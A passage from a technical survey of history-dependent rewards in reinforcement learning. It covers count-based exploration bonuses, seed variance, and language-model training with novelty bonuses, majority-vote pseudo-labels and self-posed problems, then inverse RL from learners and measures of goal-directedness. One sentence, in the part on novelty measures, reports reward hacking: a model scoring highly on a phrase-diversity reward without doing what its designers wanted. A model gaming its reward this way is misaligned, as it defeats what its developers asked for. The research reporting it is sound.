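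If a restart erases lifelong counts, the agent again receives large bonuses for visiting places it already knows. Suppose an agent has visited each of 1,000 rooms 400 times, so a bonus of $1/\sqrt N$ has fallen to 0.05, and it now stays in a workroom that gives a reward of 0.3 per step. After the restart, each of the other rooms gives a bonus above 0.3 for its first 11 visits. If the agent can move freely and always follows the higher immediate reward, it may make about 11,000 visits to these rooms before it stays in the workroom again, ignoring the workroom's own bonus. The next hundred visits to a single room now give a total bonus of 18.6 instead of 4.7. A restart can therefore change a policy that was close to settling, even though the environment is the same.

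Losing the normaliser can instead shrink the bonus. If raw prediction errors and their spread are both around 0.01, the normalised bonus is about 1. If the system restores the predictor but resets the spread estimate to 1, the bonus drops to about 0.01 until that estimate recovers.

Losing the counts could occasionally help. Carlson describes detachment, in which an agent partly uses up the bonus at the edge of explored territory, drifts away and never finds its way back. Fresh counts would make the route back attractive again. Losing counts that reset every episode does no harm if the restart falls between episodes. These effects follow from the formulas, but no published experiment seems to measure them.

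### Exact repeats, similar scores and similar behaviour

An exact repeat uses the same seed and produces the same policy. *GzDRL* (2026), a training system built on the Gazebo robot simulator, achieved this on a hovering task. Five separate runs with the same seed had identical learning curves and network parameters at every checkpoint. With different seeds, the final return was 18.08 ± 1.27 and no checkpoints matched. Exact repeatability helps with finding bugs, but it doesn't make an algorithm reliable, since a method that fails on half of its seeds can still produce identical results each time a seed is reused.

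Most benchmarks measure whether scores are similar across seeds. Agents with similar scores can still behave differently, as do the agents that circle a ring of rooms in opposite directions.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes similar behaviour an explicit goal alongside high return. It compares the action probabilities of policies from independent runs and averages the difference over a reference distribution of states,

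$$\mu_{\text{ref}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mathcal A}\left[d^\pi\right],$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the training algorithm and $d^\pi$ is the occupancy of a policy $\pi$ that it produces. Differences in states that no policy visits therefore don't count. One drawback is that two algorithms may visit different states, so their consistency figures may not be directly comparable.

The studies of bonuses mostly compared scores:

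| Study | Runs per setting | What it compared across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bellemare and colleagues | 5 | Scores, with quartiles and extremes |
| Burda and colleagues | 3 to 10 | Scores and, in some tests, rooms found |
| Ali Taïga and colleagues | 5 | Scores |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10, or 5 on harder MiniGrid tasks | Scores |
| Malegaonkar and colleagues | 10 | Success rates |
| *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* | 3 | Scores |

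The number of rooms found is a rough measure of behaviour, because agents from two runs can find the same number of rooms and act differently in them.

### How many seeds are enough

If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ between two methods takes about

$$n = 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each. This assumes roughly normal scores, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026) does this calculation for a measured spread between runs and arrives at about 16 seeds per method for a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. By the same formula, a comparison with five seeds can reliably detect only differences of about $1.8\sigma$ or more, and one with three seeds only $2.3\sigma$. Many of the smaller differences between bonuses on Atari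 are therefore uncertain, though the largest are harder to dismiss.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured the effect of extra seeds by running 20 seeds in each of eight environments. On average, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Using only a few seeds can also make a method look steadier than it is. If a method fails in one run out of five, the chance of seeing no failures is 51% with three seeds and 11% with ten.

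### Whether the changing bonus causes the spread

Malegaonkar and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of spread with and without a bonus, because they changed only the bonus. The table gives the mean success rate and standard deviation over 10 seeds in their cue task, where guessing succeeds half the time. With the wide view, the agent can see the object it must later match without going to look for it.

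| Network and view | No bonus | Elliptical bonus | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, wide view | 0.76 ± 0.22 | 0.96 ± 0.07 | 0.98 ± 0.03 |
| GatedDeltaNet, narrow view | 0.76 ± 0.17 | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.03 |
| RetNet, narrow view | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.79 ± 0.19 |
| Mamba-2, narrow view | 0.86 ± 0.14 | 0.76 ± 0.23 | 0.91 ± 0.06 |

A changing bonus doesn't always make runs differ more. In the first two rows, runs are more alike with a bonus. The LSTM's result without one is close to what we'd see if half the runs learned the task and half kept guessing, and with a bonus nearly all of them learn it. In the third row, the spread grows with a bonus because every RetNet run was guessing without one, which left little room for variation. With Mamba-2, one bonus widened the spread and the other narrowed it.

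These figures show the effect of having a bonus. They don't isolate the effect of its dependence on history, because a bonus also changes how much reward the agent receives and where it receives it. Yuan and colleagues came closer to varying the history dependence itself in one test, where they updated the bonus's networks at 100%, 50%, 10% or 1% of the usual rate. Lower rates make the reward change more slowly. Performance was generally robust, with no rate clearly best, but the bonus still depended on the agent's own data at every rate.

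The left-or-right explanation for RND's discrepancy resembles the urn models, where an early accident can have a lasting effect. However, an agent with a fixed reward could also get stuck after an early turn. The SOFE experiments don't settle whether the reward's dependence on history is responsible, because showing an agent its counts also gives it a map of where it has been.

None of these studies isolates history dependence as the cause of the spread. An experiment could do so by saving the complete state of one run and starting many copies from it with different random numbers. In half the copies, the bonus would depend on the copy's own visits. In the other half, it would follow a recording of the bonus state from another run, so it would change realistically over time but not depend on what the copy did. If the first group varied more, feedback from the agent's own data would be the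 likely cause. If that feedback doubled the standard deviation of the scores, about 18 runs per group would usually be enough to detect it, assuming roughly normal scores. A game like Montezuma's Revenge would probably require more runs, because its scores cluster around a few outcomes.

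## Evidence from training language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, each with some reasoning and a final answer. The program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

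$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

This correctness reward is fixed. It becomes history-dependent if researchers add a novelty bonus, replace the answer key with the model's own majority vote, or reward the model for posing problems it can only just solve.

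### Counting final answers

Training on correctness alone makes a model's answers less varied. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared training runs with an equal number of responses from the untrained model. The training runs solved questions faster at first, but the untrained model eventually solved more. Answers became less varied even on questions the model had never solved. Every advantage is zero on those questions, but the same weights produce the answers to all questions, so training on other questions changed these answers too.

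They therefore added a count-based bonus. A model can write too many different responses to count, but the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. The bonus is $c/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. The weight $c$ was 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.2 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The updates applied only to the reasoning, not the final answer, to stop the models from earning the bonus by putting a new number at the end of old reasoning.

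The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers did harm. The bonus's $1/\sqrt N$ rate suits a slot machine, whose payoffs are noisy, but one check settles whether an answer to a maths question is right.

Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the signal is positive for answers the model has given fewer than four times and negative for those it has given more than four times. This could penalise a model for always being right, so Song and colleagues switch the bonus off when every response in a group is correct. They also tried a penalty for repeating an answer within the current group, which needs no record of earlier training.

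The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of a single response on maths tests at the end of training. MATH and the harder DAPO are the collections of training problems.

| Addition to the correctness reward | Llama, MATH | Llama, DAPO | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 39.9 |
| Plain count bonus | 23.3 | 20.8 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| Count bonus minus a constant | 22.8 | 24.2 | 39.1 | 41.9 |
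| Penalty for repeats in the group | 23.8 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 41.2 |

Each figure is an average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points. The gain of 4.6 points for Llama on DAPO is large compared with that deviation, but several of the other gains are not. The penalty for repeats also preserved more variety. For Qwen trained on MATH, at least one of 32 responses was correct on 61.0% of test questions with the penalty, 57.8% with the count bonus minus a constant, and 59.3% with neither.

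Song and colleagues point out that subtracting a constant does not change the average update. The improvement over the plain bonus must therefore come from the subtraction's effect on individual small groups, or from switching the bonus off when every response is correct.

The correctness reward still determines the direction of learning when a group contains both right and wrong answers. In a mixed group of eight, a wrong response has an advantage of −0.38 or lower, and the bonus adds at most 0.2, so the total stays negative. But when every response is wrong, the bonus is the only signal, and it favours the wrong answers the model has given least often. Song and colleagues kept $c$ constant throughout training, so the bonus weakened only as the counts grew.

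### Estimating how familiar the reasoning is

Counting answers is harder when there are many ways to write a correct one, as with database queries. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how familiar each part of a response is. Each time a state comes up, their system flips 20 coins, records heads as 1 and tails as −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the state. Because the flips are random, the network's error is lowest when it outputs the average of all past flips for that state. After one visit, each average is 1 or −1, so its square is 1. After $n$ visits, the expected square is $1/n$, so the mean of the 20 squared outputs estimates $1/n$.

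The network is a second copy of the language model with a small module on top, and a state is its internal representation of the text up to a given token (a word or part of a word). The bonus state $\phi$ is this network's weights.

Three filters decide which tokens count towards the bonus. The first keeps the 30% of tokens in each response with the highest estimates, the second keeps only runs of neighbouring high-scoring tokens, and the third removes irrelevant material such as stray code or meaningless repetition. The system averages the remaining estimates over the length of the response and takes the square root. It then standardises the result within the group and replaces negative values with zero. If $E$ is the outcome and $w$ its weight, the new advantage is

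$$A' = \begin{cases}\min\left(A + wE,\ 1.5A\right) & \text{if } A \ge 0,\\ \min\left(A + wE,\ 0.5A\right) & \text{if } A < 0.\end{cases}$$

If $wE$ is 0.4, a correct response's advantage rises from 1.73 to 2.13. A wrong response's advantage would rise from −0.58 to −0.18, but the cap holds it at −0.29. Novelty can increase the credit for a correct response or reduce the penalty for a wrong one by up to half, but it can never reverse the sign. An advantage of zero stays zero, so the bonus has no effect on questions where every response is wrong, which is where Song and colleagues' bonus is the only signal. It also has no effect on a model that always answers correctly.

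Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems. The bonus raised average accuracy across six benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO, and from 42.2% to 44.9% with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. With GRPO, it also raised the number of AIME 2025 competition problems that the model solved at least once in 256 tries from 15 to 18 out of 30.

Another experiment in the paper trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. On Spider, a benchmark outside the training data, the bonus raised accuracy from 74.7% to 78.0%. But it restored less than a quarter of the variety that training had removed, as measured by the share of Spider's tasks the model solved at least once in 16 tries. That share was 94.6% for the untrained model, 82.9% after GRPO, and 85.6% after GRPO with the bonus.

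Without the filter for irrelevant material, average maths accuracy was 38.9%, lower than with no bonus. The filter seems to prevent the bonus from rewarding novelty that has nothing to do with the task, as happened with the agent watching television static.

Zhang and colleagues report no repeated seeds, so gains of one to three points are hard to judge. They also kept the bonus until the end of training. Its weight falls towards 10% of its peak at step 200, but the GRPO maths runs stopped at step 120, when their formula gives 44% of the peak. The bonus does not necessarily shrink as counts grow, because the system standardises it within each group.

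Researchers have tried many other measures of novelty. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists studies that use random network distillation, differences in meaning, or the model's internal representations. Wang and colleagues count the distinct short phrases within a single response, so their measure does not depend on the training history. They found that maximising this count directly led to reward hacking, in which the model scores highly without doing what the designer wanted. They instead penalise repetition, as well as responses that are too short and have the wrong answer.

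### Rewards from the model's own votes

Some methods train a model without an answer key. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025), Zuo and colleagues train a model on the test questions. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common final answer serves as the label. Training uses 32 of the responses, each of which gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The reward for an answer therefore depends on the current model, which depends on all its earlier training.

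Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A is the majority answer, so it earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. The average reward is 0.6, so A's advantage is 0.4 and B's is −0.6 (without dividing by the standard deviation). These numbers are the same whether or not A is correct. The table shows the probability of A over three updates for a model that can give only these two answers, using exact gradients and a step size of 1.

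| Updates | Majority-vote reward | Correctness reward, A correct | Correctness reward, B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 48% |
| 2 | 79% | 79% | 36% |
| 3 | 84% | 84% | 26% |

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer tends to 1 whether or not it is right. The reward therefore works as well as an answer key when that answer is correct, but otherwise trains the model away from the correct answer.

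Accuracy can still rise a lot at first. Suppose a model's answers to each of 100 questions split 60–40, and the majority answer is right on 70 questions and the minority answer on the other 30. The model's accuracy starts at $0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 54\%$. If every majority grows to 100%, accuracy reaches 70%, but the model now always gets the other 30 questions wrong.

When a split is close to even, chance can decide which answer wins, as in the majority urn. B gets more of the 64 votes than A only about 4% of the time with a 60–40 split, but about 39% of the time with a 51–49 split, so two runs with the closer split could easily settle on different answers.

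Papers report large gains from this method. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.7% to 73.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark and from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that the larger Qwen3-8B improved from 26.5% to 47.1% on AIME 2024.

### From agreement to collapse

A model can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed this after longer training (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems, with 32 responses per question. On all three, accuracy on separate test problems roughly doubled before peaking. On MATH and a collection of older AIME problems, that peak matched the peak of a model trained with correct answers.

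On the harder DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward from its own votes rose sharply. By step 1,200, the model answered every question with "1" surrounded by incoherent text. A small training penalty for moving away from the original model did not prevent the collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues do not state how many seeds they ran.

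A model can still reason correctly after collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that had learned to answer "0" to science questions. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. Similarly, *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models scored about the same on coding and general knowledge tests before and after this kind of collapse in maths.

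In the most informative remedy they tried, Shafayat and colleagues took the majority votes from the original model once and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that with updated votes. The fixed labels also contained mistakes, but the model could no longer change them by changing its own answers. This is fairly direct evidence that the reward's dependence on the learner's own behaviour contributed to the collapse. The studies of exploration bonuses could not show that this dependence contributed to differences between runs.

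Shafayat and colleagues also avoided collapse by training on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. The model agreed with itself about 90% of the time early on, so it had little left to learn from the reward, and they warn that longer training could still cause a collapse. Another option is to stop training early, and a labelled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find a good stopping point. The vote can't be phased out the way a bonus can, because no correctness reward would remain.

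Collapse is less likely when the model trains on a small test set. When trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer to each. All its responses to a problem then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. Accuracy held steady, but the model could no longer correct any wrong answers.

If the correct answer's probability falls to 1%, more than half of 64-response votes will not include it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to detect when correct answers are disappearing and to act before a wrong majority takes hold. In one of its comparisons, this raised the average score on four maths benchmarks from 57.6% to 59.7%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds outside evidence by using a tool to check answers before the vote, which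 raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 20.8%.

The problem remained in late 2026. A survey from August, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), concludes that safeguards reduce the bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. In November, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that training made a small Qwen model better on some competition problems and worse on others. It attributes the losses to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority answers. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026), also from November, proposes a law for predicting lock-in.

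### Posing problems of the right difficulty

A model can also write its own training problems. Problems that it always solves or never solves teach it nothing under GRPO, so researchers reward it for writing problems that it sometimes solves. The set of such problems changes as the model improves.

Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, trains one model in two roles. As the proposer, it writes a specification of what a short program must do. As the solver, it makes eight attempts to write the program with a proof that it meets the specification, and a checking tool called Verus accepts or rejects each one. The solver earns 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 otherwise. Yang considers three rewards for the proposer, where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed:

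| Successful attempts out of 8 | Exactly one success | $4p(1-p)$ | $e^{-8p} - e^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main run uses the "exactly one success" rule. If each attempt has a 1 in 8 chance of success, a specification earns the reward 39% of the time. Once the solver improves to a 1 in 2 chance, the same specification earns it only 3% of the time. The rule in the last column gives the highest reward to problems that may be unsolvable, so it relies on separate filters to exclude them.

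Yang started with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, which solved 0.4% of the problems in the Dafny2Verus benchmark. Supervised training on verified examples raised this to 26.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 81.5%. An earlier method in which a model also proposes and solves problems had reached 65.6%. Both methods trained on the benchmark's specifications. In a separate run trained only on problems derived from Dafny2Verus, accuracy rose from 8.8% to 36.2% on a second benchmark and from 6.2% to 17.2% on a third.

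### How ANCORA handles the drifting reward

The proposer learns only from fresh rewards, so outdated ones do not directly affect its updates. But each new specification is a variation on an earlier one, and the system chooses which to vary based on past rewards. It treats this choice as a bandit problem in which the rewards drift over time. For each earlier specification $q$, it keeps a count $n(q)$ and a reward total $s(q)$, and after every step it multiplies both by a factor slightly below 1, such as 0.995. In the simplified version that Yang analyses, the system then applies the UCB rule to the discounted average reward, $s(q)/n(q)$, and the discounted count.

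With a factor of 0.995, a reward from 200 steps ago has about 37% of its original weight. The count for an unused specification also shrinks, so its exploration bonus grows back and the system eventually tries it again.

To measure the drift, Yang takes the largest change in any specification's expected reward at each step and adds these changes up over the $T$ steps of training. The total is the variation budget, $\Upsilon_T$. Adapting known results for drifting slot machines suggests that the regret is roughly

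$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{K\,T\log T}{1-0.995}} + C_2\,\frac{\Upsilon_T}{1-0.995},$$

plus a small correction, where $K$ is the number of specifications in recent use. Yang presents this as a guide to how regret might scale rather than a theorem, and likewise offers no proof that training converges. For 2,000 steps and Yang's upper limit of 4,800 for $K$, the first term is about 120,000 times an unknown constant. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the regret could never exceed 2,000 anyway, and Yang agrees that the number is no useful guarantee.

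In a small experiment, discounting old rewards did not prevent collapse. In both runs that used the discounted average, the proposer stopped writing valid specifications, with the valid share falling below 30% at step 300 in one run and step 420 in the other. A third run used a score that never falls instead, and 77% of its specifications were still valid after 528 steps, although they had become much less varied. According to Yang, the average led the system to favor recent rewards and abandon specifications that had reliably produced valid variations.

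The solver is rewarded only for correctness, as judged by Verus, and never for difficulty. The difficulty reward can still affect the solver by influencing which problems it practises on and by changing the weights that both roles share. When Yang trained only the proposer, accuracy fell below its starting level by step 400. Accuracy levelled off when Yang trained only the solver, and at step 499 it was 14.4 points lower than when both roles were trained. The difficulty reward stays on until the end of training and need not fade, because the proposer can keep looking for harder problems.

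All of these results come from single runs. Yang gives an interval of 76.7% to 86.2% for the main result, but it reflects only the choice of test problems, not the variation between training runs, which could be large. In one comparison of the three proposer rewards, the run with the exponential reward fell from 49.9% to 17.3%, while the other two stayed stable. In later runs with other settings, each reward sometimes worked and sometimes collapsed.

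## Inferring a goal from the behaviour of a learner

An observer who sees what an agent does, but not its reward, can try to work backwards to a goal. This is inverse reinforcement learning. It takes a record of states and actions and looks for a reward function under which those actions would be optimal or nearly so. Many reward functions fit any record, including a reward of zero everywhere, so the observer needs a way to choose among them. A common approach assumes that the actor picks better actions more often:

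$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ under a candidate reward, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the actor picks the best action. The observer prefers rewards that make the recorded actions probable.

The formula does not account for learning, because it keeps $Q$ and $\beta$ fixed throughout the record. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) points out that this assumption fails when people are still finding out what they like. With a count bonus, the reward also changes as the agent acts.

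### Six choices between two rooms

In the example of two rooms off a hall, suppose the agent has no task reward. It always enters the room with the larger count bonus and breaks ties at random.

| Choice | Earlier visits (left, right) | Bonus, left | Bonus, right | Room entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | left (tie) |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | right |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | right (tie) |
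| 4 | 1, 2 | 0.71 | 0.58 | left |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | left (tie) |
| 6 | 3, 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | right |

An observer who assumes a fixed preference sees three visits to each of the two rooms and concludes that the agent is indifferent. If each choice is a coin flip, this sequence has a probability of 1/64. Under the rule "enter the less visited room", its probability is 1/8, because only the ties are random. After 20 choices, the sequence would be 1,024 times more probable under the rule than under indifference, but the observer can only make this comparison if they consider the rule as a hypothesis.

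An observer who lets the reward vary over time can fit the six choices perfectly, with a preference that flips after choices 1, 3 and 5, but that fit does not predict choice 7. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) recovers time-varying rewards of this general kind, and its tests include mice in a maze. If a mouse avoided corridors it had just searched, its inferred reward could keep changing even though the mouse followed the same rule throughout.

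A novelty-seeking agent's choices can also look contradictory. For example, an agent chooses between two rooms at a time from three it has not visited, A, B and C, and breaks ties alphabetically. It picks A over B, then B over C. When the choice is between C and A, it picks C because it has already visited A. No fixed ranking of the rooms fits all three choices.

### Helping a person who is still learning

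In Chan and colleagues' model, a person plays a slot machine whose arms have fixed average payoffs that the person doesn't know. In each round the person asks for an arm, a robot decides which arm to pull, and the person sees the payoff. The robot sees only the requests.

If the person already knew each arm's average reward and made only random slips, the robot could pull the most requested arm and its expected total loss would stay finite. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person instead always asks for the arm with the best average so far, the same robot and the person can keep each other on a worse arm forever. If the person asks most often for the arm with the best average so far, a robot that accounts for the person's learning can avoid this by occasionally pulling every arm itself, so that the person's averages become accurate.

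The experiments used simulated people, four arms and 50 rounds. One simulated person asked for the arm that looked best 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise. A robot with the right model of this person raised the total reward by 2.13. A robot that assumed the person already knew the payoffs lowered it by 3.95. One that assumed a different learning strategy lowered it by 2.18, so it isn't enough to know that someone is learning.

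The results also show that seemingly inconsistent behaviour can be informative. A person who repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss never settles on one arm, but the robot can infer the last payoff from each request. With the robot's help, this person did almost as well as the best unassisted strategy.

### Working back from successive policies

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, extend the problem to environments with many states. They assume that each new policy $\pi_2$ is a "soft" improvement on the last policy $\pi_1$, which means that

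$$\pi_2(a\mid s) \propto e^{Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\alpha},$$

where $Q^{\pi_1}$ includes a reward for acting randomly and $\alpha$ is that reward's weight. An observer who knows both policies can invert this step:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha\ln\pi_2(a\mid s) + \alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s')\right)\right].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. The recovered reward differs from the true one only by a potential-based shaping term, so both have the same optimal policy.

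In a small grid world, the two observed policies scored −19.7 and 0.72, while a new agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible. Jacq and colleagues then gave the observer only samples of behaviour from four kinds of learner. The observer outscored three of them and scored slightly below the fourth, which used Q-learning.

Jacq and colleagues also experimented with four simulated robots, scaling scores so that the learner's first observed policy got 0 and its last got 1. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three robots but −0.99 on the one-legged Hopper. The researchers suspect that the Hopper's frequent falls early in training made lying on the ground look rewarding.

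Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, drop the assumption that every policy improves on the last. They assume instead that the learner moves its policy parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises its return, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The observer looks for the fixed weights $\omega$ that best explain the moves:

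$$\min_\omega \sum_t \left\lVert (\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t) - \alpha_t G_t\,\omega \right\rVert^2.$$

The matrix $G_t$ describes how changing the parameters would change the features the agent collects, and $\alpha_t$ is now the learning rate. If the observer has only trajectories, it first estimates each policy by imitation and then estimates the learning rates and weights in turn.

In a grid world with five kinds of region, Ramponi and colleagues' method recovered the reward weights from all four learners, including one that used Q-learning, while Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the policy-gradient learner. Ramponi and colleagues' method also found a useful reward for the Hopper robot, but the reward it recovered for another robot, the Reacher, led to slower learning. The robot comparison is uneven because Ramponi and colleagues' method received hand-chosen features, while Jacq and colleagues'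 method had to fit a neural network. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) combines imitation of each policy with a neural-network reward and tests this approach on simple motion planning.

### When the reward itself depends on the data

In all of these methods, the true reward is fixed and only the learner's knowledge or policy changes, so none of them covers a learner whose reward depends on its own data.

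In the six-choice example, averaging could hide how the agent's reward changes. Suppose the agent considers only the next bonus and chooses softly, with $\alpha = 1$. For the counts in the table, Jacq and colleagues' formula would put the left room's reward 0.29 below the right room's at choice 2, 0.13 above it at choice 4 and 0.08 below it at choice 6. Each figure is correct for that choice, but an observer who averaged all six choices would get −0.04 and conclude that the agent is nearly indifferent between the rooms.

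Ramponi and colleagues' method might be easier to adapt. An observer who has seen every visit can calculate the count bonus. If $1/\sqrt N$ were one of the features, the bonus would have a fixed weight that the method might be able to estimate along with the task reward. Nobody seems to have tried this. With random network distillation, the observer would also need the parameters of the bonus networks.

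The closest existing case is a slot-machine player that follows an upper-confidence rule such as UCB. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that an observer can estimate the payoffs from such a player's choices, with a precision that depends on how much the player explores. The earlier example with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5 shows why exploration helps. Under the UCB rule, the worse arm gets about 2,500 of the first million pulls, so its bonus is about 0.105, while the better arm's is 0.005. The rule keeps the two arms' scores nearly equal, so the payoffs must differ by about 0.10. An observer who took the 2,500 pulls for random mistakes would miss this. The observer in the paper already knows what kind of bonus the player uses and infers only the fixed payoffs.

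In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer rewards that depend on history, but from an expert's behaviour rather than a learner's. They represent the reward as a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks relevant events. A finite automaton couldn't track lifetime counts, because they grow without limit.

The newest theory also assumes a fixed true reward, but part of the theory may extend to fading bonuses. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first assume the observer knows only that the learner's regret grows more slowly than time. The observer can then identify good actions but not the full reward. For example, a learner that always goes left might value only the left room, or value both rooms equally.

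They get a stronger result for a learner that chooses softly and whose reward estimates approach the truth. The observer can infer the rewards from how often the learner takes each action, and the observer's average error tends to zero if it knows $\beta$ and the sum of the rewards. A fading count bonus appears to satisfy the assumptions when there is only one state, because soft choice keeps every count growing in proportion to time $T$, so the errors due to the bonus add up to only about $\sqrt T$. The observer would then recover the task reward and treat the novelty-seeking as temporary error. This is an inference from their theorem, and it doesn't extend to a reward such as $-\ln q$, which need not fade.

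Even a good inference from a learner's behaviour may recover only what the learner believes. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) therefore tries to infer the learner's beliefs about the payoffs, without needing to know its exact algorithm. For example, if a learner has abandoned the better arm after four unlucky pulls, its choices reflect its low estimate of that arm rather than the arm's real payoff.

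### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a goal even for a system that has none, so some researchers ask how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A device follows a rule from inputs to actions, while an agent usually takes the best action for some goal. With equal prior odds,

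$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over possible goals and error rates, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over possible rules.

In Orseau and colleagues' grid world, a triangle moves among coloured balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent rather than a device. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. A triangle that turned from the magenta balloon to the green one counted as an agent only when the formula allowed for changes of goal, which it treats as increasingly rare.

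MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead compare a goal's predictions with random guessing. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a utility function $U$ and a set of actions $\mathcal A$, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t) - \ln\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\right)\right],$$

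where $\pi_\beta$ is the softly optimal policy for $U$. If the goal is unknown, they take the highest score over a class of utility functions.

For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. The score also depends on what the utility may refer to. If it may refer to the mouse's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because a utility that rewards copying a policy makes that policy optimal.

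### Frozen counts and running counts

No published study seems to have applied either measure to an agent trained with a count bonus, so the results below are inferences from the formulas. Suppose an agent has learned to enter the less visited of the two rooms, and an engineer freezes its policy and the counts it observes.

If the counts stop updating before choice 4, the agent always goes left, and its MEG for a utility that favours the left room is 0.69 per choice, the maximum. If they stop before choice 5, it picks at random and its MEG is zero. If they stop before choice 6, it has the maximum MEG for a utility that favours the right room. As with the three rooms in a row, the apparent goal depends on when the counts stop.

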